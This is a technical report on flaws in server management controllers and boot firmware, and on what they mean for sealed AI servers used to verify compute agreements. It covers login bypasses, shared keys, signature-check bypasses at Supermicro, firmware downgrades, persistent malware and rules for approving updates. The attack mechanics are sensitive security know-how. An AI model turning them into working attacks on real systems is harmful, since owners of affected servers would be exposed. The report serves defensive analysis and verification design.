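In June 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the 2025 flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, making it the first BMC flaw on the list. According to a speaker on an Eclypsium podcast, a former CISA official explained that the agency receives reports of attacks from outside parties and verifies them before adding a flaw. The listing is therefore good evidence that somebody exploited this flaw, but it doesn't show how often. Attackers had already exploited other BMC flaws. Moore's history of the subject includes the use of an HPE login flaw from 2017 and a ransomware campaign in 2018.

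An owner who already has administrator rights gains nothing from this kind of bypass. But if a verifier held the passwords and left the owner connected to the management network, the owner could use the bypass to become an administrator without a password.

### Errors in tracking a login

During the six-message exchange, the BMC must track which user is logging in, which methods the two sides agreed on and whether the caller has proved they know the password. If the software skips a check or accepts messages out of order, the BMC can open a session for someone who hasn't proved they know the password.

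Google's security researchers reported a flaw of this class, CVE-2021-39296, in OpenBMC in 2021. According to the flaw database Vulners, specially crafted IPMI messages let an attacker bypass authentication in OpenBMC 2.9 and take full control of the system. The attacker needed network access to the IPMI service but no account. The flaw also received a severity score of 10, and OpenBMC's developers made five changes to fix it.

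Moore's 2026 study found more errors of this kind across several manufacturers' products:

- accepting the final proof for a login that had never named a user
- checking the proof against a constant in the firmware instead of the user's password
- misreading the agreed methods, so that a session required no authentication
- letting a caller reassign a session that was already open

Moore also found that three vendors' software accepted unprotected commands in sessions set up to encrypt and authenticate every message. In each case the BMC relied on the sender to mark whether a message was protected. An attacker who knew or could guess a live session's number could insert commands with that session's rights. Three separate teams made this mistake, which suggests that the standard makes it an easy one.

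Moore counts only one protocol-level finding, the 2021 OpenBMC flaw, between 2013 and the new study. That count may be slightly low. thenote.app's *VU#163057*, a copy of a notice from a body that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, describes session hijacking in several manufacturers' BMCs, caused by weak random numbers and a failure to enforce the agreed protections.

On 15 September 2026 Moore's company, runZero, disclosed critical authentication-bypass and privilege-escalation flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software. Moore's slides for the DEF CON security conference in August had listed two OpenBMC errors that fit this description and may be the same flaws. One let a caller redirect a live session, and the other involved a default key left in place of a user's own. Dell, Supermicro, H3C and NVIDIA all build on OpenBMC, so a flaw in the shared code can affect many products, and each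 manufacturer has to adopt the fix separately.

Errors also occur after a successful login, when the BMC checks what the user is allowed to do. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-7868 reports that users with read-only accounts on its OpenBMC-based controllers could make themselves administrators through the web interface. A verifier might keep the administrator account for itself and give the owner a read-only account to monitor temperatures and power. On the affected IBM machines, the owner could have used that account to become an administrator.

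A 2026 flaw in the password-change function of Cisco's Integrated Management Controller let a remote attacker with no account change any user's password, including an administrator's, according to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*.

### Keys that every machine shares

Some manufacturers ship BMCs with a valid credential that the owner may not know about. Moore found one in Huawei's BMC software, a default key for SNMP, which is a protocol for monitoring network equipment. The key belongs to an administrator account and lets its holder reset the system and upgrade firmware. It still works after the owner changes the account's password. An attacker needs only the key and network access to the SNMP service.

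Manufacturers often publish firmware so that customers can install updates. Anyone can then download it and extract a shared key, which will work on every machine that uses it. Moore counted 13,669 devices that relied on a private encryption key found in published firmware. These devices were not necessarily open to anyone, because many of the keys protect a connection or identify a device and do not by themselves grant administrator access.

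A shared administrator key could let a server's owner regain access to the BMC without breaking the seal, even if a verifier had changed the BMC's passwords to take control of it before sealing the server. The owner could extract the key from an identical machine or from a firmware download. The verifier would have to examine the firmware, since the list of user accounts might not reveal the key.

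### Memory errors before login

A BMC has to process some input before a user logs in, at least the username and password. If the software copies that input into a buffer too small for it, the excess can overwrite neighbouring memory and change what the processor does next. An attacker may then be able to run code on the BMC without logging in.

NVIDIA's team found such an error in AMI's firmware, in code that logged information during authentication. An attacker needed only to reach the login service to exploit it. The team wrote a working exploit fairly easily because the firmware lacked protections that have been standard on ordinary computers for years, such as randomising the positions of programs in memory and preventing the processor from running data as code.

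Moore found another case in the HPE iLO4 service that handles SSH, a common method of remote login. Moore used this error on real hardware to recover the factory administrator password over the network without any credentials, and confirmed that the password worked by logging in. Separate permissions for each section of the BMC would have limited the damage, but the internal service that supplied the password did not check which program was requesting it.

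### What the published flaws have in common

The login overflow was one of 18 vulnerabilities that NVIDIA's team found in AMI's firmware. Two team members presented the work in 2023. The team had no source code, so it worked out how the software operated from a firmware image, and it built nine working exploits. Several of the flaws required a login but gave the user far more power than an administrator should have. One interface let a logged-in user read and write the memory of the program that handled IPMI commands. Another gave access to the user database, where the team found the encrypted passwords and the keys to decrypt them. AMI fixed the flaws after NVIDIA reported them.

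Flaws that require a password are less alarming to an outsider than flaws that don't, but they may be more useful to an owner because they can give control over the BMC's own software, as Pantsdown did.

Lee and colleagues searched the public vulnerability catalogue for BMC-related terms, collected 358 entries from 2020 to 2025, and assigned each a root cause based on its description. About 90% of the flaws were coding mistakes, and 245 of the 358 came from failing to check input properly. About 9% were design faults, such as a poor division of privileges or an insecure update process. The design faults tended to receive higher severity scores than the coding mistakes.

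Of the 358 flaws, an attacker could exploit 209 over a network and 38 from a neighbouring network, while 111 required local access, which generally means running software on the host. By the catalogue's classification, none required physical access, so a sound tamper boundary would have blocked none of them. Physical attacks on BMCs seldom appear in this kind of record, but they do exist, and Lee and colleagues cite one from 2018.

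The study is less reliable as a ranking of manufacturers. HPE had the most entries (69), followed by NVIDIA (49), but a company that looks hard for flaws and publishes them will have more entries than one that does neither. NVIDIA and AMI also each issued catalogue numbers for the flaws in AMI's firmware, so some flaws may appear twice. More usefully, Lee and colleagues found that NVIDIA and AMI had more design faults than most other vendors, including weak separation between host and BMC. A verifier would need that separation if the owner kept control of the host.

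### Searching 40 vendors' firmware with AI

In August 2026 Moore presented "Lights Out", the broadest search for BMC flaws described here, at the Black Hat security conference. Moore gathered 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and used language models to help take them apart, read the code, suggest possible flaws and test them. The models processed 38 billion tokens (fragments of text) in about a month. They generated only 161 million of these, and the rest was mostly stored context that they read again.

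Half of the tokens went on measuring how common the flaws were, 6% on developing exploits, and 5% on unpacking and analysing the firmware. Finding a possible flaw apparently took few tokens compared with checking whether it was real and how many machines had it.

The software went through repeated rounds of unpacking, analysis and testing. Each possible flaw was recorded as a lead and then challenged, and most were refuted. The remaining leads were tested in emulation, in which an ordinary computer imitates the BMC's hardware, and then on real machines where Moore had suitable ones. Six complete firmware images ran in emulation, and that testing revealed two login bypasses. Moore also tested nine physical servers, covering five models from two vendors.

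The study produced 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors. Moore rated nine as critical, 14 as high severity and 100 as medium, low or informational. Since the physical tests covered only two vendors, many of the findings must come from code analysis, emulation or scans. Moore had 620 raw leads by 11 July and recorded 396 failed experiments. These totals come from different dates and count different things, so they can't be combined to give a success rate.

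Moore also compared eight language models on one part of HPE's iLO4 software, using 12 possible weaknesses that Moore had rechecked line by line. All eight models reported six of them, while two were each reported by only one model. Some models exaggerated a weakness or described a security check that did not exist in the code. Moore used agreement between models to filter out these errors. This is sensible with thousands of files to read, but strictly requiring agreement would also have discarded the two weaknesses that only one model reported.

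Besides finding new flaws, the project's AI rediscovered a Lenovo flaw that was already public. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) analyses that flaw. Four attempts at fuzzing, or sending a program large amounts of malformed input to make it crash, produced no crashes.

runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected product families, including OpenBMC, AMI MegaRAC, Supermicro, HPE iLO and Dell iDRAC. The company is withholding technical details until each manufacturer has had time to respond. Outsiders can't yet check many of the individual findings, though the September disclosure and the catalogue numbers already reserved make it unlikely that the main results are spurious.

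### How many devices were open

Moore built a scanner to estimate how many devices an attacker could take over without a password. It examined devices on the public internet and an anonymised sample from internal company networks. The slides give two totals for the internet, 126,151 and 125,430. The table uses 125,430, the total used in Moore's before-and-after comparison.

| Measure | Public internet | Internal sample |
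|---|---|---|
| Remote-management devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Open without credentials, from flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open without credentials, including Moore's findings | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Gave out a password-derived code | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The share rose from 2.0% to 22.9% because Moore's work revealed flaws that the devices already had. Only four of the attack chains Moore found need no credentials, and they affect three vendors' software, so the rise probably comes from a few flaws in very common products. Fixes should reduce the share again, at least among owners who install them.

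The internet percentages are also lower than they would be for real devices alone, because the total includes 27,796 hosts that Moore classified as decoys, which researchers set up to attract and study attackers. The scanner did not test these hosts for flaws. Removing them would raise the 22.9% to roughly 29%, almost the same as in the internal sample, which had no decoys.

In the DEF CON slides, Moore gives a different comparison, with a rise from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% internally. These figures also count default and weak passwords, which explains the higher starting points but not why the final internet figure is lower than 22.9%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but both comparisons put the final share between a fifth and a third.

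Far fewer BMCs are visible on the internet now than in 2013, when Threatpost reported that Moore had found 308,000 that answered IPMI. The two scans were not designed to be compared, but such a large fall probably reflects a real change in how owners connect their machines.

### From administrator to firmware and host

An attacker may go through up to five steps to take over a BMC: opening a session, becoming an administrator, gaining root access to its operating system, altering its firmware and reaching the host. Moore's chains of flaws were often enough for the first three steps, but the last two were harder.

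An owner normally begins with administrator rights, so two of the steps are already complete. Moore often found that the next step, from administrator to root, was possible, and most of the 123 findings apply to someone who already has a valid login. Root access lets the owner change the BMC's running software, falsify its readings and intercept its messages. A verifier therefore can't assume that an administrator account limits the owner to the commands an administrator is supposed to have.

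The last step, reaching the host, is easy if it only means booting the host from a chosen disk image, which takes an ordinary feature. Breaking into the memory of a running host can be harder. In the DEF CON slides, Moore calls running code on the host "trivial" from HPE's iLO, because iLO has a window into host memory. Moore had only partial success on servers with ASPEED's chips, where an attack through the newer AST2600 could write to the host's memory but not read it.

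The DEF CON slides also weaken the case that the AST2600 protects NVIDIA's current racks from Pantsdown. Unlike the Black Hat version, they list that chip among those that ship with open bridges, and note that an attacker can sometimes clear protections after the firmware has set them. NVIDIA chooses its own settings, so the slides do not establish that a GB200 is vulnerable, but a verifier should test those settings on the actual machine.

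### A sealed server on its owner's network

The internet scans cannot be used to estimate how likely an outsider is to break into a sealed AI server. Such a server would presumably sit on an isolated management network that internet scans could not reach. The scanned devices also include many old, general-purpose machines. Moore also warns of survivor bias, because easily exploited devices are less common on the internet than inside companies. Attackers or owners may already have dealt with many of the weakest ones.

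The internal sample is a closer comparison, and its results are worse. They suggest that owners often treat a private network as sufficient protection and leave weak BMCs running on it. But it is unclear how representative the sampled company networks are, and a well-run AI data centre could do much better.

The scans are more informative about the quality of the software. A flaw in a BMC's login remains after the server moves to a private network. Fewer people can reach it, but the owner still can. If a verifier held the passwords, the owner could collect a password-derived code over IPMI and test guesses against it for months without causing a failed login. The owner could also try every other login flaw with nobody else watching the traffic.

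A verifier could remove some of these opportunities before sealing the server. Disabling IPMI would eliminate the password leak and the errors in tracking an IPMI login. Long random passwords, different for each machine, would protect against guessing. But Redfish would remain, and it has also had serious flaws. Moore found Redfish on 84,765 internet hosts, about twice as many as responded to IPMI in the same scan. He also found web-interface flaws that attackers could exploit at every level of access, from none to administrator.

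An owner also has more time than most attackers. They could buy an identical server without a seal, practise attacking its firmware without risking detection, then use any attack that works on every sealed machine running the same version. Moore's study suggests that AI has made finding flaws much less work, since one project examined 40 vendors' firmware in about a month. A verifier can use the same methods to find flaws before approving a server, but it has to patch the sealed machines before an owner exploits any flaws it missed.

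## How firmware is checked, updated and corrupted

A patch for a BMC usually arrives as a firmware image, a file that contains the controller's operating system. If the software already running on the BMC accepts the file, it writes the image to flash memory and restarts the controller. Attackers want to install their own code the same way, because code stored in flash memory can run every time the controller starts.

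*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the American standards agency NIST, recommends mechanisms that protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and recover from attacks quickly and securely. A BMC can do one of these well and the others badly. NIST also notes that hardware relies on configuration data as well as firmware, so an attacker may not need to change the code.

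### Signing and delivering an image

The manufacturer builds the firmware image and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the image changes. It then signs the hash with a private key. The BMC holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one.

A valid signature shows who released the code, but not whether the code is safe, because the manufacturer signs the mistakes along with everything else. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) counts about 8.9 million lines of C in a BMC's start-up program, kernel and libraries, compared with 6.5 million in a standard build of the Linux kernel.

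An administrator downloads the firmware image and uploads it to the BMC. Before uploading it, they can compare the file's hash with the one on the manufacturer's website to detect a corrupted download. This doesn't stop an owner from deliberately installing altered firmware, so a verifier has to rely on the check inside the machine.

### Supermicro's three rounds of fixes

The server maker Supermicro had to repair that check three times. Ivanov (2025), also in an article called *Broken Trust*, describes how its BMCs generally validate an update:

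1. The BMC takes the public key from its own flash and the signature from the uploaded file.
2. It reads a table inside the uploaded file that lists the regions of the image.
3. It computes one hash over all the regions that count as signed.
4. It checks the signature against that hash and, if they match, allows the update.

The weakness was in the second step, because the table that determined which bytes the hash covered came from the file that the BMC was checking. An attacker could build an image with the genuine signed code in an unused area, a table that directed the check there, and different code where the BMC would start. The signature check would pass, and the BMC would then run code that the signature didn't cover.

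NVIDIA's offensive security team found the original flaw, CVE-2024-10237, which Supermicro patched in January 2025. An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC to exploit it, and could then gain lasting control of both the BMC and the host. Supermicro listed two other flaws in the same bulletin, both memory overflows in the code that checked uploaded firmware images, so an attacker could use a malicious image to exploit the BMC during the check, before the image was accepted.

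Ivanov, of the firmware security company Binarly, bypassed the first fix. Supermicro then patched that bypass and a similar flaw in a different version of the check, but Binarly bypassed both patches.

| Flaw | Public disclosure | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | The uploaded file determined what the signature covered |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | The first fix restricted the table's entries but still accepted a substitute table |
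| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | A second version of the check, used on other boards, had the original weakness |
| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | The fix for CVE-2025-7937 did not ensure that the signature covered the table in use |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | The fix for CVE-2025-6198 had a similar gap |

One of the failed fixes removed the restrictions that the first had added. According to *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), the January 2026 versions ensure that changing the table or any important region also changes the hash. Ivanov reviewed the new code and considers the problem fixed, with two reservations. Supermicro kept the same signing keys. It also put the new check for one family of boards in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the older checks ran in a more protected environment, so someone with root access to the BMC might be able to bypass the new check.

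Supermicro listed nearly 100 boards and modules affected by CVE-2025-6198, and 33 affected by CVE-2025-7937. It knew of no malicious use of either flaw and gave both a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. The score is below the maximum partly because an attacker needs high privileges, but a server's owner normally has them.

Other manufacturers besides Supermicro had weak checks. Moore's 2026 study found an unnamed vendor whose firmware images seemed to carry only a checksum, which detects accidental damage but can be recalculated by anyone who alters the file. Another vendor's BMC read its public key from a file that an attacker could replace, so the attacker could sign an image with their own key. Both are failures of what NIST calls protection, and an attacker could exploit either without breaking the cryptography.

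### Old versions with valid signatures

A signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the code it covers. An administrator could therefore bring the flaw back by reinstalling an old official version, unless rollback protection blocks the installation. The device stores the minimum version number it will accept in protected memory, and raises that number when the manufacturer wants to rule out older versions. Designers often use a hardware counter that can only increase, so that an attacker can't lower the minimum.

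Ivanov found that a Supermicro board with a root of trust could be downgraded from firmware version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33. Binarly's later advisory, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), reports that the newest firmware at the time still accepted version 01.03.47, which contained the vulnerability CVE-2025-6198. An administrator could therefore undo the fix for that vulnerability by installing one of Supermicro's own files.

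The January 2026 firmware blocked the downgrades that Ivanov tried, but apparently as a side effect of new layout rules. Older images store some regions in places that those rules forbid. If a serious flaw turns up in the January 2026 version, later versions with the same layout might still accept a downgrade to it. New signing keys would have been a cleaner solution, since firmware that trusted only the new key would reject everything signed with the old one.

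Host firmware has the same problem. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in the security processor inside AMD's server chips. AMD patched the flaw in 2024, but reinstalling older firmware could expose it again. That attack requires physical access, so a sound tamper boundary should prevent it. Downgrades through a BMC do not require physical access. Moore lists forced downgrades among the techniques for running code on BMCs and hosts.

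If an update makes a server unreliable and the minimum allowed version has gone up, rollback protection prevents the owner from returning to the last version that worked. The manufacturer has to release another version, and on a sealed server technicians can't replace the flash chip while they wait.

### Checking the code again at start-up

Secure boot should check the image in flash every time the BMC starts. A small program fixed in hardware checks the bootloader, the bootloader checks the kernel, and the kernel or bootloader checks the rest. Checking at every boot matters because an attacker may have bypassed the official update process and written to the flash another way, for example through the Pantsdown bridges.

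On the Supermicro board with a root of trust, the BMC checked its bootloader at start-up but not its kernel, so Binarly's altered kernel ran whether or not the root-of-trust feature was on. Ivanov's account of the January 2026 fixes covers only the update check. If the start-up check still does not cover the kernel, an attacker who can write to the flash some other way could run an altered kernel without defeating the update check.

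Binarly had also found that the start-up process on some Supermicro boards used test keys, which are meant for development. Supermicro responded in part that separate logic checked images with its production keys. CVE-2025-6198 then showed that this logic could fail too, so neither check reliably made up for weaknesses in the other.

Petrie and Aarne describe another attack, which requires physical access. The attacker alters the firmware, then briefly disturbs a chip's voltage as it checks the signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept the altered code. The seal helps prevent this by keeping the attacker's equipment away from the chip.

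### An unsigned settings file

Administrators can save a BMC's settings to an archive and restore them later, which is useful for configuring hundreds of machines. Moore found that one manufacturer's BMC accepted unsigned archives. An attacker could use one to place a file where the BMC would run it as root at start-up. The flaw, CVE-2026-65221, affected about four generations of hardware.

The BMC calculated a checksum for the archive but ignored the result. The manufacturer had also wrapped the archive in several layers of encryption and encoding. Moore's Black Hat slides do not name the manufacturer, but the DEF CON slides show a Supermicro settings file with the same ignored checksum and four such layers. Every key needed to unwrap that file was in the published firmware, so the layers only slowed anyone trying to read it.

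Moore rated the flaw medium severity, and an outsider would first need a privileged login. It is more serious in a sealed server whose owner has administrator rights. The owner could exploit the flaw without altering the firmware, so a hash of the firmware could still match the official version. Resetting the BMC does not remove the file. A verifier would have to check the settings as well as the code, or prevent the BMC from running anything stored among its settings.

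### Changes that survive a clean-up

In 2021 the security company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, malware that infected the firmware of HPE's iLO4 controllers and could wipe the host's disks on command. According to Moore, it had been present since about 2020. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, iLOBleed simulated the upgrade and remained installed.

*Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, an Ars Technica article from September 2025, reports that iLOBleed also survived operating-system reinstalls and disk replacements. The malware used a flaw that HPE had patched four years earlier, but the owners of the infected machines had not installed the patch. All three of NIST's aims failed. The attacker got in through the old firmware, the infected BMC reported its own version, and the attacker controlled the normal method of recovery.

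In 2019, Eclypsium demonstrated Cloudborne, a weakness in how cloud companies reuse servers that they rent out whole, and rated its severity at 9.3. A tenant could alter the BMC's firmware or add an IPMI account before returning the server. Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* explains that the provider might then prepare the server for its next customer without rewriting the BMC's firmware, leaving the earlier tenant's changes in place.

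Eclypsium's severity score for Cloudborne deserves some caution, because Cloudborne was a demonstration by researchers and Eclypsium sells products that monitor firmware. But the business of renting out whole machines has grown, and Eclypsium names CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda among the companies that promote it for AI work. A sealed server could also have many tenants during its life, and each would depend on what the provider cleaned after the previous one.

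Reinstalling the host's operating system cleans the host's disk and little else. The table compares it with other ways of cleaning a server.

| Action | What it replaces | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstalling the host's operating system | Software on the host's disk | BMC firmware, settings and accounts; host boot firmware; firmware in GPUs, network cards and drives |
| Replacing the disks | The disks and their firmware | All of the other firmware, and the BMC's settings and accounts |
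| Resetting the BMC | Some or all of its settings and accounts | BMC firmware, and a file planted through the unsigned restore |
| Updating the BMC through its own software | BMC firmware, if the update is real | Settings, or everything if malicious software fakes the update |
| Rewriting the BMC's flash chips with external equipment | Whatever those chips hold | Firmware elsewhere in the server |

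The last method is the most reliable for a BMC, but it requires opening the server. A sealed server therefore needs an internal substitute, such as a separate chip that can hold the BMC in reset and restore its flash from a clean copy. The chip helps only if the BMC can't alter the copy or block the recovery.

### Who may approve an update

NIST observes that owners may rarely or never update a device's firmware. A sealed AI server couldn't safely be neglected in this way. Supermicro issued fixes for BMC flaws in January, September and November 2025, and in January, June and July 2026. Its June 2026 bulletin credits the red team at CoreWeave, the AI cloud company, with finding a flaw in the BMC's email settings that could let an administrator permanently compromise the controller. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) lists another flaw that let an authorised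 user run code.

Someone must therefore have the authority to approve new firmware for a machine that nobody may open. In practice, this means holding the signing keys that the machine accepts. An approval rule can require signatures from any *k* of *n* parties.

| Who signs | Who could approve a harmful version | Who could block a needed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer alone | The manufacturer, or anyone who steals its key or can compel it | The manufacturer |
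| Owner alone | The owner | The owner |
| Any *k* of *n* parties | Any *k* parties acting together | Any *n* − *k* + 1 parties that refuse |

Manufacturers usually hold this authority today. They have the source code and can respond quickly, and this works well against outside intruders. It is much less suitable for a treaty between rival states, because the manufacturer's home government might force the company to sign firmware with a hidden weakness, and the other side would have no independent check. Supermicro's repeated fixes also show that an honest manufacturer can approve a bad patch.

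If only the owner could sign firmware, the owner could be confident that nobody would install foreign surveillance software on its machines, and could repair a flaw without waiting for anyone. But the owner could also sign firmware that ignored the verifier's rules, so the verifier could not rely on any guarantee that depended on that firmware.

Petrie and Aarne propose that several parties jointly approve updates to flexHEG's guarantee processor. If three of five parties must approve, two dishonest parties can neither approve a harmful version nor block a fix. Requiring all five would let any one party veto a security patch. They also suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a large majority for replacing the whole system and a smaller one for adjusting a number within an agreed range. An update could also change who approves later updates, which presumably needs the highest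 threshold.

Joint approval is harder to arrange for a whole server than for one small processor. The firmware in a DGX B200 comes from many companies, and each component normally accepts only its own manufacturer's signature. Unless manufacturers redesign those checks, an update would need both the manufacturer's signature and the group's approval, and something in the server would have to enforce the group's approval. The group would also need to understand what it was approving. Reviewing the changes between two versions is more realistic than reviewing millions of lines for every patch, but a known flaw would stay unpatched during the review.

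Approving a firmware update doesn't ensure that it gets installed. Petrie and Aarne distinguish voluntary updates, which owners install if they choose, from enforced ones. Voluntary updates are enough if the verifier only needs an accurate record of which version a machine ran. If the machine has to follow a new rule, something must stop it from running the old version.

One proposal is to use licences that expire. The guarantee processor would stop the accelerator if it ran too long without a new licence, or if the licence specified a minimum version newer than the one installed. Licences could arrive by any channel, so the machine wouldn't need an internet connection. The processor would need a reliable way to measure time, because if it counted operating cycles instead of days, an owner could leave the chip idle and save permitted use for later.

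This scheme was designed for the guarantee processor's own firmware. To enforce a minimum version on the BMC as well, the processor would need a trustworthy report of what the BMC had loaded, which attestation is meant to provide. It couldn't rely on the BMC's own account of its version, because compromised firmware can falsify it, as the iLOBleed case shows.

### Sixty days with a known flaw

Suppose the guarantee depends on the BMC, and on day 0 researchers publish a flaw that lets an administrator take control of a sealed server's BMC. The manufacturer ships a patch on day 30, and the verifier requires every machine to have it by day 60.

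From day 0 to day 30, every sealed server of that model is vulnerable and nobody can repair it. The owner can attack the whole fleet without breaking any rule about updates. runZero's interim advice is to limit management access to trusted addresses, but that doesn't restrain the owner, who runs the management network. The verifier could suspend use of the machines, but that would shut down a data centre for a month because its owner might cheat.

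From day 30 to day 60, the owner has the patch but doesn't have to install it. Comparing the old and new firmware can also show which code the manufacturer fixed, which helps anyone who hasn't yet worked out the attack. A cheating owner's best plan is probably to exploit the flaw, leave a change that will survive the update, such as a file among the BMC's settings, and then install the patch on time.

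An owner who refuses the patch should lose the right to use the machine after day 60, but can keep running the old version until the last licence issued for it expires. With 30-day licences, the verifier can meet the deadline by requiring the new version in every licence issued after day 30. With 90-day licences, one issued for the old version on day 29 would remain valid until day 119. To meet the deadline, the verifier would have had to stop approving the old version on day −30, a month before the flaw became public.

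Shorter licences close that gap but create more work and more chances for an honest owner's machines to stop by mistake. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The licences could then enter a secure site without opening a path for secret data to leave.

An owner might also install the patch, wait for the verifier to check it, and then go back to the old version. Rollback protection prevents this if the patch raises the stored minimum version number. An owner who already controls the BMC might instead fake both the installation and the version number.

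The owner has less time when researchers keep a flaw private until a patch is ready. Binarly told Supermicro about one of the third-round flaws on 16 October 2025, and Supermicro disclosed it 93 days later, on 17 January 2026, in the same month as the patch. Such timing removes most of the first interval in the example, at least for owners who learn of the flaw from the announcement. But an owner who finds the flaw first and tells nobody faces no deadline.

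The patch also has to work. The original Supermicro flaw became public in January 2025, and the company took a year to fix the underlying problem. A verifier using the 60-day rule would have recorded full compliance in the spring of 2025, even though an administrator could still install altered firmware on every patched machine. The verifier should have someone try to bypass the patch before setting a deadline.

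Supermicro issued six rounds of fixes between January 2025 and July 2026, or about four a year. If the flaws behind each round left the same machine exposed for 60 days, with no overlap, it would be vulnerable for 240 days a year. If patches were ready on the day of disclosure and installed 30 days later, the total would fall to 120 days. These figures are illustrative, since no single board had every flaw and some flaws would not help an attacker defeat a guarantee.

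### When support ends

Eventually the manufacturer stops issuing patches. HPE has already shipped what Moore describes as the last firmware for iLO4, yet many companies still use those controllers. Unless HPE makes an exception, any flaw found in that version will stay unpatched.

The verifier could then stop issuing licences and retire the machine, or let technicians open the enclosure under inspection, replace the outdated parts and reseal it. It could also have someone else write patches, but that group would need the source code and a signing key the machine accepts. Both would have to be arranged before the server was sealed, because a machine that accepts only the manufacturer's key can't accept anyone else's without an update from the manufacturer.

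Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an older generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. A support contract for sealed servers would have to last at least that long, and longer if the agreement also covered less demanding uses. It would have to include the BMC and every other component the guarantee relied on, because supporting only the GPU would leave the rest of the trusted part unpatched.

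Owners have their own reason to worry about the end of support, because whoever controls the licences could make expensive hardware useless. Petrie and Aarne consider a permanent fallback, a minimal set of rules under which the accelerator could always run at reduced speed. Nobody could revoke it, so owners would be safe from a total shutdown. But fixing a flaw in the fallback would require the owner's cooperation.

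## Host processors and boot firmware

Root access gives a server's owner complete control of the host's operating system, but more privileged code runs beneath it, normally controlled by the chip maker or server maker. A verifier that distrusts the owner's operating system might still rely on that code, for example to block unapproved software at start-up. The code would then have to withstand someone who already has root, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to bypass it.

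### Layers of privilege

Most servers use x86 processors from Intel or AMD. The table lists the layers of software on such a host, starting with the least privileged.

| Layer | Its job | What it can do to the layers above it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Running a user's program | Nothing is above it |
| Operating system | Sharing the machine among applications | Read, change or stop any application |
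| Hypervisor | Dividing one machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system | Pause an operating system, read or change its memory, and choose which hardware it sees |
| System management mode (SMM) | Handling low-level hardware events; often guarding the flash chip that holds the boot firmware | Pause all of them and read or change their memory |
| Security controller | Starting the chip and managing some of its keys | Keep the main processor from starting, or undermine the checks and encryption that the other layers rely on |

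Confidential computing limits some of these powers, for example by encrypting a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it.

System Management Mode (SMM) runs a part of the boot firmware that stays in memory after the operating system has started. A special hardware signal makes the processor stop its current work, run SMM code from a reserved region of memory, and then resume. The operating system can't read that region, and a short delay may be the only detectable effect. Server makers use SMM for jobs they don't want the operating system to interfere with, such as approving changes to the boot firmware's flash chip.

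The security controller is a small separate processor inside the main chip, with its own firmware. AMD calls its version the Secure Processor, and Intel's nearest equivalent is the Converged Security and Management Engine.

Microcode is a set of instructions inside the processor's cores that defines how they carry out some of the instructions that programs use. Chip makers fix processor faults by issuing microcode patches, which the processor loads again each time it starts. Someone who could load a malicious patch could change the behaviour of every layer that runs on those cores, including SMM.

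NVIDIA's Grace processors use the Arm design instead of x86. Arm numbers its privilege levels from EL0, for applications, to EL3, for the most trusted firmware. The operating system normally runs at EL1 and a hypervisor at EL2. Grace has no SMM, and its operating system doesn't load microcode patches, so flaws in AMD's chips don't apply to a GB200 tray. However, the operating system sends requests to firmware at EL3, which has power over it similar to SMM's. If that firmware failed to check a request properly, it could give an owner a comparable route from the operating system into the firmware.

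### From power-on to the operating system

Like a BMC, a host starts in stages, and each stage is supposed to check the next. The details vary between manufacturers, but the sequence on an x86 server is roughly as follows.

| Stage | What starts | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code built permanently into the chip | None; everyone has to trust it |
| 2 | The security controller's firmware | Chip maker's signature |
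| 3 | The first block of boot firmware | Server maker's signature, if the server maker has enabled this check |
| 4 | The rest of the UEFI firmware, including SMM code | Depends on the server maker's design |
| 5 | Start-up code from add-in cards | Secure boot, if enabled |
| 6 | The bootloader, from a disk or the network | Secure boot, if enabled |
| 7 | The operating system's kernel | Usually checked by the bootloader under secure boot |
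| 8 | Applications | Usually none |

Some servers, including the DGX B200, also have a root of trust on the board for the host's boot firmware.

The check at stage 3 exists because the first block of firmware can't credibly check itself. 3mdeb's *The Dasharo Path to HSI-3*, a firmware company's account of its work on laptops, explains Intel's version, Boot Guard. The hardware checks the first block before running it, and can refuse to start the machine if the check fails. The manufacturer can fix the accepted signing keys by fusing, an irreversible change to the chip. Nobody can undo this, even an owner with root access, so treaty partners couldn't later replace the manufacturer's key with their own.

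3mdeb also describes measured boot, in which each stage hashes the next and stores the hash in the TPM. This leaves a record that someone can check afterwards, but it doesn't stop bad code from running.

Secure boot, at stages 5 to 7, is easier for an owner to change. The firmware keeps one list of keys it accepts and another of software it bans, and an administrator can often edit the lists or turn secure boot off from a settings menu. NVIDIA's security team found that someone using the BMC's remote keyboard can reach that menu.

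Correct settings may not be enough, because the list of accepted software can include something dangerous. The operating systems that use secure boot rely heavily on Microsoft's signature. Schneier (2026), in *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot*, reports that the security company ESET found 11 defective "shims", small programs that extend secure boot to Linux. At least one dated from 2013, and all still had valid signatures. They made secure boot trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years. An owner would only need to keep a copy of one and find a machine that hadn't blocked it.

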